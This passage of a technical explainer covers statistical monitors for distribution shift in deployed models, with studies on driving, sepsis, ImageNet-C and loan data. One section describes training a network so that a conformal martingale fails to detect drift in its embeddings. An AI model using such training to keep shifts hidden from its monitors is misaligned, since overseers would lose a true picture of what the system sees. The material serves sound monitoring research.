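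An autoencoder can also reconstruct a strange input well, because its training rewards good reconstructions of ordinary inputs but doesn't penalize good reconstructions of strange ones.

### Distance to a learned centre

Deep support vector data description, or deep SVDD, trains a network for anomaly detection directly. The network φ turns each input into a short list of numbers, and training moves these lists as close as possible to a fixed centre c. It does so by minimizing

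(1/m) · Σ ‖φ(tⱼ) − c‖² + a penalty on large network weights.

The score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖².

Scoring an input this way takes little compute, because the monitor runs the network once per input and compares the result with a single point. The main danger is that training can produce a network that maps every input to c. The training loss and all scores are then almost zero. Since all the scores tie, each p-value is just the random number u, so the test would still be valid but could never detect anything. To prevent this, Cai and Koutsoukos followed earlier advice to leave out bias terms and bounded activation functions, and to set c to the network's average output before training.

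The problem can still occur in milder forms. Training rewards the network for removing differences between ordinary inputs, and some of those differences may matter in a later shift.

### The driving-simulator study of 2020

Cai and Koutsoukos tested the last two scores in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away. One network estimated the distance from camera images, and another controlled the brakes. The training images covered rain settings from 0 to 20, and settings above 20 counted as a shift. The rain changed the images but did not affect the road or the car. In one shifted episode, the error in the estimated distance reached almost 11 metres, and the car hit the stopped vehicle.

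The study used 8,160 training images, 2,040 calibration images and 200 braking episodes, 92 of which had a shift. The autoencoder detector drew N reconstructions of each frame, while the SVDD detector used the last N frames. Each row of the table covers two choices of threshold.

| Detector | N | False alarms in 108 ordinary episodes | Misses in 92 shifted episodes | Average delay in frames | Median time per frame |
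|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 17.9 to 19.8 | 19 ms |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18.7 to 19.3 | 37 ms |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 17.6 to 18.5 | 75 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 15.1 to 20.9 | 2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 14.4 to 17.8 | 2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 12.0 to 13.3 | 2 ms |

Both detectors did well, but deep SVDD detected problems sooner and took less time to process each frame. At 20 frames a second, the detection delays ranged from 0.6 to just over 1 second. At its initial speed, the car covers about 25 metres in 0.9 seconds. The autoencoder with N = 20 could not have run live on the test computer, because it took 75 milliseconds per frame and a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds.

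In a second experiment, black lines painted on the road misled a network that steered the car directly from camera images. The detectors flagged all 105 episodes, although only 69 ended in a crash. Every episode contained painted lines, so this experiment cannot measure the false-alarm rate.

#### Does the guarantee apply?

The paper claims a "well-calibrated false alarm rate". This is reasonable for one p-value from one frame, but not for the detectors' bets, which use many p-values.

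The autoencoder detector treats the p-values of N reconstructions as independent and uniform. The reconstructions are independent given the image, but if that image is hard to reconstruct, all N errors are large. In the extreme case, where all ten reconstructions of a frame have the same p-value, about one ordinary frame in twenty would have ten p-values of 0.05 or less. That is enough to raise the mixture of power bets from 1 to about 2,100. With a threshold of 100, more than 5% of ordinary frames would cause a false alarm, instead of at most 1%. Averaging the errors into one score per frame, for calibration images as well, would solve this particular problem.

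Successive frames are also alike, so the SVDD detector's capital would keep growing even on ordinary drives. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this and recalculate the capital from only the last N frames. They also say that the p-values in this window may be neither independent nor uniform. Even with independent p-values, Ville's inequality would not cover the detector, because it applies to one bettor who keeps playing with the same capital, and a sliding window starts a new bettor with every frame, 20 times a second. A smaller problem is that the p-value formula leaves out the new frame itself. A frame stranger than all 2,040 calibration images therefore gets p = 0, and a power bet then multiplies the capital by an infinite factor.

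The detectors' low false-alarm rates therefore come from their thresholds, not from the theory. The thresholds were chosen to keep the average delay below 25 frames, and the paper mentions no separate episodes for this search. Even without tuning, 0 false alarms in 108 episodes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7% (one in 37 braking manoeuvres) at the 95% confidence level. The study is good evidence that learned scores can separate light from heavy rain in real time, but the 1% guarantee of a conformal martingale does not apply to its detectors.

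### The model's own outputs

The cheapest score uses what the monitored model computes anyway. A classifier assigns a probability π_y(x) to each possible label y, and the entropy

H(x) = −Σ π_y(x) log π_y(x)

is high when the classifier is unsure. With two labels, probabilities of 50% and 50% give an entropy of 0.69, while 99% and 1% give 0.06. Liu and colleagues use entropy to detect corrupted photographs, and also mention the classifier's confidence, the probability of its most likely label.

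These scores can only reflect changes that affect the model's output. Suppose a sepsis model gives a risk of 20% both to elderly patients with a mild fever and to young patients with a rapid pulse. If the second group replaces the first, the scores stay the same even though the patients are different. A model can also be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. A shift may then lower the entropy, so a test should bet on both increases and decreases in entropy.

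*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a two-sided p-value, which is small if the score is unusually high or low. The classifiers it monitors are language models that screen text for harmful content. With one setting of the bets, the test detected every shift for classifiers built on encoders (models designed to represent text), but only 57–77% of shifts for those built on decoders (models designed to generate text). The scores of these decoders vary widely even without a shift, so shifted inputs stand out less.

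### Which data may shape the score

A score fitted to the reference set can cause false alarms. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest training input, and the reference set is made up of those same training inputs. Each of them is its own nearest training input, so it scores 0. Any new input that isn't an exact copy scores higher than all of them, so the first p-values are close to zero and the capital rises sharply even though the input distribution hasn't changed. Learned scores cause the same problem less obviously, since an autoencoder usually reconstructs its training images better than new ones.

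The usual solution, as with the wines, is to fit the score on separate data. If data are too scarce to split, the score can instead treat all ranked observations symmetrically. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* does this by giving each of the t inputs so far its distance to the nearest of the others:

sᵢ = min d(xᵢ, xⱼ), with the minimum over all j from 1 to t except i.

The method treats all inputs alike, so the newest input and the older ones can be neighbours of each other. Shuffling the inputs would shuffle the scores in the same way, which is all that the argument with the bag of tiles requires. The drawback is computing time, because the method compares every pair of inputs. The 410,000 sepsis predictions in Kopanitsa's study would require about 84 billion comparisons. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* avoids this by using shorter samples from the sequence.

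Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values*, give a more general rule, under which a score may use the ranked observations only as an unordered collection but may use any other data in any way. Their method searches a complete record for the time of a change. When it ranks the observations before a candidate time, the later ones count as other data, so the score can learn from them what the new inputs look like. A live monitor has no later observations to learn from, which is a serious disadvantage.

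### The best score for a known shift

Suppose we knew both the density r of the old inputs and the density q of the new ones. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that the best score would be their ratio:

s*(x) = q(x) / r(x).

Their theorem considers independent inputs, of which the first k come from r and the rest, including the newest, from q. Among all fixed scores, the density ratio gives the newest input the highest expected rank and so the smallest expected p-value. No other score gives a higher probability of rejecting the null hypothesis at the same level. The result extends the Neyman-Pearson lemma to tests that use only ranks. It applies to a single p-value, not to the detection delay of a long series of bets. The paper also proves an analogous result for e-values, the kind of evidence that betting produces.

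Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values*, apply this to covariate shift. With labels, the best score is the ratio of the joint densities of x and y. But P(y given x) is the same before and after the shift, so it cancels:

q(x) · P(y given x) / (r(x) · P(y given x)) = q(x) / r(x).

Under a pure covariate shift, the best score therefore does not use the labels, even if they arrive immediately. The density ratio also does not depend on the scale of measurement, because replacing lactate with its logarithm multiplies both densities by the same factor.

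An invented example shows how much depends on the kind of shift. We consider two possible shifts at a hospital that divides its patients into three age groups.

| | Before | Shift A: older patients | Shift B: fewer middle-aged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Middle-aged | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Old | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Average p-value if older counts as stranger | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
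| Average p-value if both extremes count as strange | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

For shift A, the density ratio is 1/3 for the young, 1 for the middle-aged and 5/3 for the old, so the best score ranks patients by age. For shift B, the ratio is 4/3 at both extremes and 1/2 in the middle, so the best score ranks patients by their distance from middle age. Each score leaves the average p-value at 0.50 under the other shift.

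If older patients count as stranger, shift B makes both small and large p-values more common. Linear bets cannot profit from that, but other bets can. If both extremes count as strange, no bets can detect shift A, because the young and the old together make up 60% of patients both before and after it. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) proves more generally that if the inputs are independent and a shift leaves the distribution of a fixed score unchanged, the p-values stay independent and uniform, so no betting strategy can make the capital grow on average. The density ratio has no such blind spot for the shift it was designed for, but it can have one for others.

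The old density r can be estimated from past inputs, but q describes future inputs, and nobody knows in advance how those will differ. With the distance and density scores, everything unlike the training data therefore counts as equally suspicious.

A team that worries about a particular shift can simulate it. For example, it could add blur to old images, train a classifier to tell the blurred images from the originals, and use the classifier's probability of "blurred" as the score. With equal numbers of both kinds, a well-trained classifier's probability rises with the density ratio, so both rank inputs in the same order, and a conformal p-value depends only on that order.

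Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining several such scores, one for each of the shifts that would matter most. A simple way to do this is to run a separate martingale for each score and raise the thresholds. With five martingales and a threshold of 500 for each, the probability of any false alarm is still at most 1%. If the capital grows by a factor of 1.4 per shifted input, as in the pipeline example, going from 100 to 500 takes only about five more inputs.

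With a complete record, one can estimate the density ratio from the data. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 1,000 normally distributed observations whose mean changed from −1 to 1 after the 400th. Their 95% confidence set for the time of the change ran from 359 to 435 when they used the true density ratio. When they instead estimated the ratio from the observations before and after each candidate time, the set ran from 324 to 424, which is about a third wider.

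Bhattacharyya and Ramdas first estimate the time of the change with a simple score, then fit a kernel density estimate to the part of the record on each side of it. They prove that, as the sample grows, the expected p-value approaches the one the true density ratio would give. This result is only about power. The method would not be safe in a live monitor, because the density estimate for the later part includes the newest input, which raises that input's own score. The p-values would then tend to be too small even without a shift.

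### What an embedding discards

Many monitors score an input's embedding, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from the input on the way to its prediction, instead of the raw image or text. Distances between embeddings take less computation than distances between raw inputs and are often more meaningful. If an object in an image moves slightly to the left, thousands of pixels may change while the embedding stays nearly the same.

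The drawback of scoring embeddings is that two inputs with the same embedding get the same score, however different they are. A network trained for prediction may discard details that don't help with the prediction, and a score based on the embedding cannot recover them. The distance measure can also ignore differences between embeddings. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* uses cosine distance in its experiments, which compares only the directions of embeddings, so a shift that only changed their lengths would not affect the scores.

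That paper goes further and trains a network so that a conformal martingale does not detect a change in its embeddings. Its aim is to make models more robust. The training minimizes

task error + λ · average capital of the martingale,

where λ sets the importance of the second term. The bettor's capital grows if the embeddings drift over time, so the network learns to remove whatever drifts, as long as the task does not depend on it.

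In one experiment, a simulated robot learned from 300 demonstrations to put a red block into a bowl. The colours of the table and the bowl changed after the first 100 demonstrations and again after the next 100. A martingale on the raw images rose sharply soon after the first change, as did one on the embeddings of a network trained in the ordinary way. A third martingale, on the specially trained network's embeddings of the same scenes, did not detect any shift.

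This helped the robot when the colours later changed much more, because the specially trained network still worked well while the ordinary network's performance fell sharply. But a martingale on these embeddings would mislead someone monitoring the inputs, because it stays low during a real covariate shift. Ordinary training can have a similar effect by accident if a network learns to ignore something that later changes. To find out whether the inputs themselves have changed, one also needs a score that does not depend on the model's embedding.

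Such training does not hide every change. The demonstrations varied only the blue and green parts of the colours, so the network could learn to ignore those and still react to a change in red. It also learned to hide changes from only one detector, so a different test on the same embeddings might still find them.

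## Why are late shifts detected more slowly, and what shortens the delay?

A conformal martingale can take much longer to detect a shift that comes late in the stream than one at the start, and a deployed model may run for months before its inputs change. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with 1,000 reference scores, the standard martingale needed a median of 31 inputs to detect a shift at the very start of the stream and 227 when the same shift came after 4,000 ordinary inputs. The usual explanations are that shifted inputs enter the reference set and make later ones look normal, and that the bettor loses capital before the shift, when no bet is profitable on average.

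### Shifted inputs in the reference set

Contamination affects every test that adds new scores to its reference set. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, drew 100 reference scores and the first 300 scores of a stream from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The next 2,000 scores had mean 1. The p-values jumped at the shift and then drifted back towards 0.5, their average without a shift. (Here, unusually high scores get p-values near 1.)

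A short calculation explains the drift. A score from the new distribution is higher than one from the old distribution with probability 0.76, but higher than another new score only with probability 0.5. If the reference set holds m old scores and k new ones, the average p-value of the next shifted input is

0.5 + 0.26 · m/(m + k).

With m = 400, this falls from 0.76 right after the shift to 0.63 after 400 shifted inputs and 0.54 after 2,000.

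Contamination of the reference set can permanently hide a weak shift. Suppose a shift initially raises the average p-value from 0.5 to 0.5 + d, where d is small. Under the linear bet 1 + ε(p − 0.5), the logarithm of the capital then grows by about εd − ε²/24 per input. The best stake, ε = 12d, makes this growth about 6d². As k shifted scores join the m old scores in the reference set, d shrinks by the factor m/(m + k), so the total growth over the rest of the stream is only about 6d²m. With 100 old scores and d = 0.05, this total is 1.5, so even a bettor who always chose the best stake would typically end with a capital of about 4.5. With 1,000 old scores, the capital could exceed three million.

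No method can avoid this problem entirely. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) consider tests that ever raise a false alarm with probability at most α, whatever the distribution of the data. For any such test and any fixed number of observations before the change, there are new distributions that the test detects with probability barely above α, however long it runs. A stream that changes after, say, 500 observations differs only in those 500 from a stream that had the new distribution all along and so contains no change to detect. If the old and new distributions are similar enough, 500 observations are too few to distinguish the two streams.

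Contamination does not explain why late shifts take longer to detect, because it has less effect the later a shift comes, when there are more old scores to dilute the new ones. With 5,000 old scores, 200 shifted inputs lower the average p-value only from 0.76 to 0.75.

### Lost capital and slow learning

Fair bets keep the bettor's expected capital constant, but the typical capital shrinks because gains and losses multiply. With a constant linear bet of ε = 1, the logarithm of the capital falls by an average of 0.045 per ordinary input. After 1,000 ordinary inputs, the capital is typically around 2 × 10⁻²⁰. If it then grows by a factor of 1.4 per shifted input, as in the pipeline example, the bettor needs 134 shifted inputs to get back to 1. Every additional 1,000 ordinary inputs add 134 more, so the delay grows in proportion to the number of ordinary inputs before the shift.

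Knowing the shift in advance does not help if the bettor starts too early. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which the betting function is exactly the density the p-values would have after the shift with an uncontaminated reference set. This bet loses about 4% of the capital on each ordinary input and multiplies it by at most 1.58 on each shifted one. Recovering the losses therefore takes at least 9% as many shifted inputs as there were ordinary ones, or 900 after 10,000.

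Practical methods bet less when there is nothing to gain. The Simple Jumper keeps an account that doesn't bet. Shaer and colleagues learn the stake from past p-values and place no bet if it is below 0.1. They tried other cut-offs in simulations with shifts at the start and after 200 inputs. With no cut-off, the capital shrank before the shift, and with a cut-off of 0.2, the bets began too late.

This protects the capital, but the stake still responds slowly to late shifts. The learning rule, the online Newton step, changes the stake after each input by 4z/a. Here z measures how much a slightly larger stake would have increased the log-capital, and a is 1 plus the sum of all z² so far. As a grows, the stake changes more slowly. For a shift of one standard deviation at the start of the stream, the stake reaches its limit of 0.5 within a few inputs. If the same shift comes after 4,000 ordinary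 inputs, each shifted input raises the stake by only about 0.0014, so it takes about 70 inputs to reach 0.1, the level at which betting starts.

This seems to be the main reason for the delays in Liu and colleagues' simulations. Every method's median capital was still between 0.37 and 1 when the shift came, so the methods had little lost capital to recover.

### Why a frozen reference set causes false alarms

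Freezing the reference set, so that no new scores are added, stops further contamination but also preserves any error already in the set. If the frozen scores happen to be slightly low, every later input looks slightly high. When the set keeps growing, scores from ordinary inputs correct such errors.

The error is small but permanent. With n reference scores, the average of the later p-values typically differs from 0.5 by about 1/√(12n), which is 0.029 for n = 100 and 0.009 for n = 1,000. A bettor who learns the direction of the error can exploit it. When d = 1/√(12n), the growth rate 6d² is 1/(2n) per input, so the capital reaches 100 after about 9.2n inputs even if the input distribution has not changed. With 1,000 reference patients, that is about 9,200 predictions, which the sepsis model in Kopanitsa's study makes in 12 to 16 days.

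Shaer and colleagues confirmed the problem in simulations without a shift. They ran a naive test, which used a frozen reference set, 100 times for each of several set sizes. Its false-alarm rate exceeded the intended 5% even when the reference set was large.

### A bet that pays for the uncertainty

Shaer and colleagues keep the reference set fixed, but they charge the bettor for its possible error. Let F(x) be the true probability that an ordinary score is at most x, and F̂(x) the share of reference scores that are at most x. The p-value of a new score X is p̂ = F̂(X). The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, published in 1956, limits the distance between the two curves. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the reference set,

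|F̂(x) − F(x)| ≤ w for all x at once, where w = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

This gives a confidence band of half-width w around F̂. The new bet subtracts a penalty proportional to w:

f(p̂) = 1 + κ · (ε(p̂ − 0.5) − |ε|w), with −1 ≤ ε ≤ 1 and κ = 1/(0.5 + w).

The constant κ keeps the payoff between 0 and 2. The penalty stops the bettor from profiting on average from an unrepresentative reference set. If there is no shift, F(X) is uniform and averages 0.5, so the average of p̂ − 0.5 equals the average of F̂(X) − F(X), which lies between −w and w if the band holds. The gain ε(p̂ − 0.5) therefore averages at most |ε|w, and the penalty subtracts that amount. The expected profit is then zero or negative, so Ville's inequality still applies.

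The table gives the width for δ = 0.1. The last column assumes normally distributed scores.

| Reference scores n | Half-width w | A bet on high p-values gains above | Smallest detectable change in the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.622 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.539 | 0.14 |
| 4,000 | 0.019 | 0.519 | 0.07 |

The last column follows from the condition for detection. After the shift, the average p-value must differ from 0.5 by more than the width of the band:

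Δ = |average of p̂ − 0.5| − w > 0.

If this holds, the test eventually raises an alarm with probability 1. Shaer and colleagues also prove that, for a shift at the first input, the expected delay is at most of order (1/Δ²) · ln(1/(αΔ)). They note that earlier work on conformal martingales had no such guarantees. If Δ is negative, no constant stake makes the capital grow on average, so the test may never raise an alarm.

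The false-alarm guarantee now has two parts. If the band holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. If the band fails, which has probability at most δ, there is no guarantee at all. The overall bound is

α + (1 − α)δ.

With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the overall bound is 10.9%, not 1%. Setting both to 0.005 lowers it to 1%, but raises the alarm threshold from 100 to 200 and, with 1,000 reference scores, increases w from 0.039 to 0.055.

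The bound is very cautious in practice, because the band has to hold at every point of the curve, while a linear bet only requires the *average* error to be at most w. At δ = 0.1, w is 4.2 times the typical size of the average error, so by a normal approximation, the bet is unfair for only about 2 reference sets in 100,000. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,100 streams without a shift, each 4,500 inputs long, with reference sets of 10 to 5,000 scores. Consistent with this caution, the method of Shaer and colleagues raised three false alarms at α = 0.05. The caution also makes the test miss some weak shifts that it would detect with a smaller penalty.

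Shaer and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary photographs with 15 kinds of artificial noise, blur, weather and digital corruption. The score was the entropy of an image classifier's predicted probabilities. The reference set held clean images, and every image in the stream had the most severe level of corruption. With at least 500 reference images, the fixed set gave faster alarms than a growing one. With 100, the penalty outweighed the benefit for some subtle corruptions. The test with the fixed set had raised no alarm after 37,500 corrupted images in 9 of 150 runs, compared with 4 of 150 for the standard martingale.

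### Many portfolios from one unit of capital

The penalized bet solves the problem of contamination but not that of late shifts. Liu and colleagues kept the bet and changed how the stake is chosen. They treat each bet as an investment in three assets: cash, which keeps its value; an "up" asset, which pays what the bet pays at ε = 1; and a "down" asset, which pays what the bet pays at ε = −1. Betting ε = 0.3 is the same as putting 30% of the capital into the up asset and 70% into cash. With 1,000 reference scores, a p-value of 0.9 multiplies money in the up asset by 1.67 and in the down asset by 0.19. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies both by 0.93 because of the penalty.

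This makes it possible to use the universal portfolio, an investment strategy that Thomas Cover published in 1991. The strategy spreads the capital over all fixed mixes of the assets and lets each share grow or shrink. After k inputs, it has at least 1/(2k + 1) of the capital that the best fixed mix in hindsight would have earned. The strategy has no learning rate or cut-off to set.

A single universal portfolio would still detect a shift slowly after a long quiet period, because every fixed mix that later profits from the shift loses money before it. Starting a new portfolio before every input solves this. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) describes a general method of this kind, which starts a separate test at every time point and raises an alarm when any of them does. But if each test has its own starting capital,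 each one adds to the chance of a false alarm.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by dividing a single unit of capital among all the portfolios in advance. The one that starts at input s receives the share

πₛ = ln 2 · (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2))

and stays in cash until then. The first portfolio gets 37% of the capital, the second 13%, and all the shares together add up to 1. The total capital therefore starts at 1 and cannot grow on average without a shift, so the false-alarm bound is still α + (1 − α)δ.

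Suppose the shift comes after 4,000 ordinary inputs. The portfolio that starts right after the shift has lost nothing, but it holds only about 1/400,000 of the capital. Capital grows exponentially after a shift, so if each input multiplies it by 1.4, making up the factor of 400,000 takes only 38 inputs. If the shift came after 40,000 ordinary inputs instead, it would take about 46. The constant bet with ε = 1 would need thousands of extra inputs for the same tenfold increase.

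Liu and colleagues prove that the expected delay grows with the logarithm of t₀, the number of ordinary inputs before the shift. The part of their bound that depends on t₀ is

(20/Δ²) · (ln(t₀ + 3) + 2 ln ln(t₀ + 3)).

The full bound is far too large to predict actual delays. For a shift of one standard deviation after 4,000 ordinary inputs, with 1,000 reference scores and α = 0.05, the bound is about 15,700 inputs, while the median delay in the simulations was 54.

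### How much faster the restarts are

The simulations used normally distributed scores whose mean rose from 0 to 1, with 100 runs for each shift time. The photograph experiment repeated Shaer and colleagues' experiment, but with up to 8,000 clean images before the corrupted ones. It covered all 15 corruptions, with 10 random orderings of the images for each. Both the simulations and the photograph experiment used an alarm threshold of 20, and the table gives median delays for 1,000 reference scores.

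| Experiment | Ordinary inputs before the shift | Restarting portfolios (Liu and colleagues) | Fixed reference set, learned stake (Shaer and colleagues) | Growing reference set, learned stake (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scores | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| Simulated scores | 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| Simulated scores | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| ImageNet-C | 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 42 | 85 | 78 |
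| ImageNet-C | 8,000 | 51 | 245 | 264 |

For immediate shifts in the photographs, the comparison overstates the restarting method's advantage, because the other two methods place no bets on the first 50 or so images. For late shifts, restarting does shorten the delay, by a factor of four to five. The last two columns also confirm that contamination matters little for late shifts. After 4,000 ordinary inputs, fixing the reference set cut the delay of 227 inputs by only 11, while restarting cut it by another 162.

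The restarting method's advantage was smaller when the mean rose gradually, by 0.015 per input. After 4,000 ordinary inputs, with 2,000 reference scores, it needed 88 inputs to detect the change, compared with 179 for the fixed set with a learned stake and 197 for the standard martingale. The proofs do not cover gradual changes.

The standard martingale does better when the reference set is small. With 100 reference images and 1,000 clean images before the shift, its median delay was 81 images, compared with 91 for the restarting method and 131 for the method of Shaer and colleagues. For the digital corruptions, which change the entropy least, the median was 114 for the standard martingale, 818 for the restarting method and 480 for Shaer and colleagues' method. The clean images had enlarged the standard martingale's reference set to 1,100, while the other two methods were still slowed by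 a set of only 100. Even after 8,000 clean images, the standard martingale was faster on the digital corruptions, with a delay of 384 images compared with 1,065 for the restarting method. It also detected every shift within 2,000 images, whereas the restarting method missed about 8%.

The choice between a fixed and a growing reference set depends partly on how many ordinary inputs a team has at the start. A bank with years of archived transactions can use a large fixed set, while a newly opened hospital ward may do better to let its set grow for a while.

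Computing time and memory also limit the restarting method, because it has to track every portfolio it has started. Liu and colleagues' fast algorithm processed 12,000 inputs in 43 seconds but used 7.8 GiB of memory. On a computer with 32 GiB, a single run can cover about 20,000 inputs, or roughly a month of sepsis predictions. A simpler algorithm took 242 seconds for the 12,000 inputs but used only 0.8 GiB.

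### Why some growth is unavoidable

If a method limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, its detection delay must depend on when the shift happens. Liu and colleagues prove this even for a detector that knows both the old and the new distribution exactly.

Suppose a detector has a false-alarm probability of at most 1% and usually detects a shift within 100 inputs. Inputs 10,001 to 20,000 form 100 windows of 100 inputs each. If nothing changes, the first alarm can fall in at most one window, so its probabilities of falling in each window add up to at most 1%. At least one window must therefore have a probability of 0.01% or less. If the shift occurs at the start of that window, the detector must usually raise an alarm there, with only the window's 100 inputs as evidence of the shift. Those inputs must differ enough from ordinary ones to make an alarm likely where it previously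 had a probability of at most 0.01%.

For later shifts, the same argument applies with more windows. Between inputs 1,000,001 and 2,000,000, there are 10,000 of them, and at least one has a false-alarm probability of at most one in a million. The detector needs stronger evidence there, and so more shifted inputs. The standard measure of the evidence per input is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old density r to the new density q:

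KL = average of ln(q(x)/r(x)) over inputs x from the new distribution.

Over d shifted inputs, the total KL divergence is d · KL. To raise the probability of an alarm from about αd/t to a substantial value, this total must be of order ln(t/(αd)). The delay must therefore grow at least logarithmically with t.

The argument does not apply to rules that only limit how often false alarms occur, such as CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. Those rules can allow the same small probability of a false alarm in every window, so their detection delay need not be longer for later shifts.

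### The optimal delay

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also restart the betting before every input, but they let the reference set grow. Their p-values are therefore independent and uniform without a shift, and they need no confidence band. Let M(k, t) be the capital at time t of a bettor who starts with 1 at input k and spreads it over several betting functions. The test raises an alarm when the weighted sum

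w₁M(1, t) + w₂M(2, t) + … + wₜM(t, t)

reaches a threshold. The weights decide which guarantee it has. If they add up to at most 1 and the threshold is 1/α, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. If every weight is 1 and the threshold is γ, the guarantee is the same as for Shiryaev–Roberts: an average of at least γ inputs until a false alarm.

For a shift after T inputs, the delay is provably about ln T / KL under the first guarantee and ln γ / KL under the second. No method with the same guarantee can achieve a shorter delay in the limit of late shifts and, for the second guarantee, large γ. Contamination disappears in this limit because a delay of order ln T is tiny compared with T old observations.

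For a shift of one standard deviation in a normal distribution, KL is 0.5, so under the first guarantee, a tenfold increase in T has to add about 4.6 inputs to the delay. Liu and colleagues' method added about 8.8 in their simulations, roughly twice the optimum. That is good for a method that uses only linear bets and incurs a penalty on each.

| Method | Reference set | What restarts | Limit on ever raising a false alarm | Proven delay |
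|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaer and colleagues | Fixed | Nothing | α + (1 − α)δ | Order (1/Δ²) ln(1/(αΔ)), for a shift at the first input |
| Liu and colleagues | Fixed | A universal portfolio at every input | α + (1 − α)δ | Grows with (1/Δ²) ln t₀ |
| Bhattacharyya and Ramdas | Growing | A mixture of bets at every input | α | About ln T / KL, for late shifts |

To reach the optimum without knowing the shift, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas must learn the density ratio q/r during the stream. They divide the stream into short blocks and draw a histogram of the p-values in each. They then reorder the ranks in the next block so that the most common values in the histogram count as the highest. For example, if shifted scores cluster in the middle of the old ones, middle scores now get high p-values, and a bet on high p-values can profit. The reordering causes no false alarms because it depends only on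 earlier ranks and is fixed before the next input arrives.

So far, this is a result about the limit, not a practical method. In the proofs, the number of bars in the histogram grows extremely slowly. By the paper's formula, under the first guarantee, the histogram has a single bar until the stream reaches e²⁵⁶ inputs, a number with 112 digits, and until then it provides no information about the inputs' distribution. A practical version would need a different schedule, which the theorems would not necessarily cover.

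The paper's simulations use a fixed score, with no learning, and a shift of 1.2 standard deviations. The restarted test's delay grew roughly with ln T, and the test detected the shifts that came latest about 350 times as fast as the standard martingale. But both tests used a power bet with ε = 0.15, which typically loses 65% of the capital with every ordinary input, so hardly any betting strategy would be slower after a long quiet period. The factor of four to five that Liu and colleagues measured against learned stakes is a better guide to what restarting gains in practice.

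## Which changes can no test of the inputs detect?

The detection delays given so far apply only when the distribution of the inputs changes. In a pure concept shift that distribution stays the same, so no test of the inputs can detect the shift, however long the test runs.

### The proof

A test of the inputs is any rule that decides from the inputs X₁, X₂, … whether and when to raise an alarm. It may also use random numbers U, such as those that break ties between scores, and anything learned from earlier labelled data. Let A be the set of all combinations of input streams and random numbers for which the rule raises an alarm. If nothing changes, the probability of an alarm is

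P₀((X₁, X₂, …; U) ∈ A) ≤ α.

Now suppose that P(Y given X) changes at some point while the inputs keep their distribution, and let P₁ stand for the probabilities in this stream. Whether the stream falls in A depends only on the inputs and the random numbers, and P₀ and P₁ give every event of this kind the same probability. Hence

P₁((X₁, X₂, …; U) ∈ A) = P₀((X₁, X₂, …; U) ∈ A) ≤ α.

A monitor with a 1% false-alarm bound therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm on a stream with this shift, and any alarm would be a coincidence. A higher α allows more alarms, but the shift doesn't make them any more likely. With CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts, the average time until an alarm is the same as without the shift.

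More data does not make these changes detectable, because the streams in the proof can be infinitely long. A better score does not help either, because the proof applies to all scores. Hallberg Szabadváry describes changes that particular scores miss, but adding another score can detect those.

A change is undetectable by any test of the inputs only if the distribution of the whole input stream stays the same, including any dependence between successive inputs. If the inputs are independent, it is enough that P(X) stays the same.

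### A model that goes from always right to always wrong

Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if X is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A model that assigns probability X to label 1 and predicts the more probable label is always right. If the rule then flips, so that inputs above 0.5 have label 0 and the rest have label 1, the same model is always wrong.

| Quantity | Before the flip | After the flip |
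|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| Average input | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of inputs for which the model predicts 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Average entropy of the predicted probabilities | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average confidence | 75% | 75% |
| Error rate estimated from the confidence | 25% | 25% |
| Share of inputs with a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6 | 20% | 20% |
| Disagreement with a second model that predicts 1 above 0.6 | 10% | 10% |

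Only the first row requires labels. Each of the other rows is the average of some function of x over the same uniform distribution, so the flip cannot change it. These figures would fluctuate in a finite sample, but the flip would not make them fluctuate more.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran a similar experiment with 1.37 million LendingClub loans from 11 years. One scenario changed the loans' outcomes but not the applications. Four monitors, which tracked the applicants' features and the model's scores, entropy and confidence, gave exactly the same readings in every time window as they did without the change. When Solozobov altered the features instead, the population stability index, a measure of how much a distribution has moved, rose by up to 1.84. A common rule of thumb treats a value above 0.2 as drift.

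The exact zero was inevitable because the same applications went through the same model, so the experiment is mainly a check that no monitor used the labels by accident.

### Why the model's outputs don't help

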